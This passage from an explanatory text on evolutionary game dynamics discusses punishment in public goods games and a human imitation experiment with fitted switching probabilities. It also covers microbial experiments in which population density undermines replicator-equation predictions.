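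The fall in contributions follows from the negative payoff difference −κ, but the rise does not show that punishers can invade. With β three times γ, punishers spread among defectors only above a threshold frequency, which is greater than γ/(β + γ), or one quarter, in groups of any size. Contributions can therefore rise only if many players are willing to punish from the beginning, as the students evidently were, because of preferences or habits that the payoffs do not include. Low contributors could also change their behaviour after a fine, or in fear of one, while a defector in the replicator model keeps defecting until it copies another player.

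The experiment was also too short to test the slow decline of punishers. In the earlier example, where one contribution in a hundred fails by mistake, the punishers' share falls from 60 to 35 per cent in about 26 units of time. Payoffs in that game differ by up to 11.6, so with one comparison per round, the decline would take about 300 rounds even at the fastest speed that proportional copying allows.

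### How players copy one another

To measure the learning rule, an experimenter has to record what each player saw before each choice. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that did this with 400 students in 25 groups of 16. Each student played a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of the cooperation problem, with four neighbours on a virtual grid for 25 rounds. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each per pairing, and two defectors earned €0.10 each. A defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40, and the cooperator earned nothing. After every round, students saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten the computer reassigned them each round.

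The probability of switching rose with the payoff of the best-paid neighbour who had chosen differently. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the pairwise-comparison formula and found an imitation strength of 1.20 ± 0.25, with payoffs in euros. By this formula, a player has a 50 per cent chance of switching if the neighbour earned the same, 62 per cent if the neighbour earned €0.40 more, and 77 per cent if the neighbour earned €1 more. Even a large payoff difference therefore leaves much to chance. Traulsen and colleagues note that results for weak selection may not apply at an imitation strength this high.

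Random switching was much more common than most models assume. When all four neighbours had made the same choice as the player, leaving no other strategy to copy, cooperators still switched in 28 per cent of 45 cases and defectors in 25 per cent of 1,400. In the first rounds, 38 per cent of choices did not fit the rule of copying the best-paid neighbour. This fraction fell by about 4 per cent of its value per round, to roughly 15 per cent by the end. A random choice fits the rule half the time by chance, so the simulation that reproduced the experiment had players choose at random in about three quarters of cases at the start.

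In the separate fits, a cooperator next to an equally paid defector switches with probability 53 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a defector next to an equally paid cooperator. The two flows would balance only if cooperators earned about €0.54 more than defectors. This figure is rough, because the fits have wide margins of error and defectors seldom saw a better-paid cooperator. If the asymmetry is real, a population of such players would drift towards defection from a mixture where the two types earn the same, whereas under the replicator equation it would stay there.

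Some of this behaviour depends on how common a strategy is, not on its payoff. Players were most likely to cooperate when all four neighbours did, although defecting would then have earned the most. Even then, fewer than half cooperated. Grujic, Rohl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent strategy updating in spatial and non-spatial behavioral experiments* because cooperation was substantially lower than models with fixed neighbours had predicted.

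Recent work has moved away from a single copying rule. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites the 38 per cent, along with newer experiments in which people often respond to others' actions and not to their payoffs, as evidence that imitation is too simple. It proposes models in which players learn from the results of their own actions. *When groups attract* (2026) cites experiments in which some people copy what succeeds and others copy what is common, and models a public goods game in which these copying rules compete. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies repeated linear public goods games, the kind in which κ is constant. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain people's choices, so it can separate players who pursue different aims in the same game.

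Some experiments show little change over time for learning rules to explain. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) compared groups' total earnings in the first and last episodes of an experiment in which contributors were either identifiable or anonymous. There were 12 groups for each order of the two conditions, and none of the four comparisons showed a significant change. With so few groups, the tests could have missed a modest trend. Group earnings could also have stayed steady while players changed strategy in opposite directions.

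### Direction and speed

Testing how fast strategy frequencies change is more demanding than testing the direction of change. In microbes, it requires growth rates that depend only on the strains' shares, but in a closed culture they also depend on the number of cells. As cells multiply, they release more of the public good and use up their food. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* notes that much of the theory assumes a roughly constant population size to keep the models simple.

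The clearest evidence against that assumption comes from the same yeast. Alvaro Sanchez and Jeff Gore found that mixtures of producers and non-producers spiral toward equilibrium, as described in Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment*. The replicator equation for two types cannot produce a spiral because it tracks only one type's share, but in these cultures population density is a second variable. The mixed cultures also survived a sudden shock less well than pure producers, which the shares alone would not show.

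A payoff difference measured at one population density may have the wrong sign at another. Chuang and colleagues warn that if their cultures grow until they stop growing, those with few producers catch up in size, and producers no longer gain overall. In *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* (2018), producers of an iron-gathering molecule in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* gained overall only for a time. Groups with more producers grew faster at first, but this advantage faded as the molecule accumulated and iron stopped limiting growth. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (2017), *E. coli* need a shared molecule to survive an antibiotic. Non-producers can cause the population to collapse, and the collapse can help producers recover.

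In experiments with people, the constant s converts units of time into rounds, so some value of s will make the replicator equation fit any observed speed of change. A real test would estimate s from one data set and use it to predict another. The simulation by Traulsen and colleagues matched the average level of cooperation, but its two parameters for random choice came from the same experiment.

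The fitted imitation strength allows a rough check against that game, where a defector always earns €0.40 more than a cooperator with the same neighbours. If each student compares payoffs with one randomly chosen player per round and never switches at random, cooperation starts at the observed 70 per cent and averages 22 per cent over the first 24 rounds. This is fairly close to the groups with fixed neighbours, where cooperators made up 27 per cent of the recorded cases. But the model is probably wrong about how cooperation changes over time. It predicts a fall below 1 per cent by round 25, which is implausible when a quarter of defectors surrounded by defectors switch to cooperating, even if they do so less often towards the end.

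Small groups make it harder to measure the path of strategy frequencies. In a group of 16, each student is 6 per cent of the population, so chance alone changes the strategy shares by amounts that the replicator equation leaves out. Semmann and colleagues told their students that the computer sometimes drew additional players from recordings of earlier sessions to imitate a larger population. The starting point is also not neutral. In the prisoner's dilemma, 70 per cent of students cooperated in the first round, before anyone had a payoff to copy.
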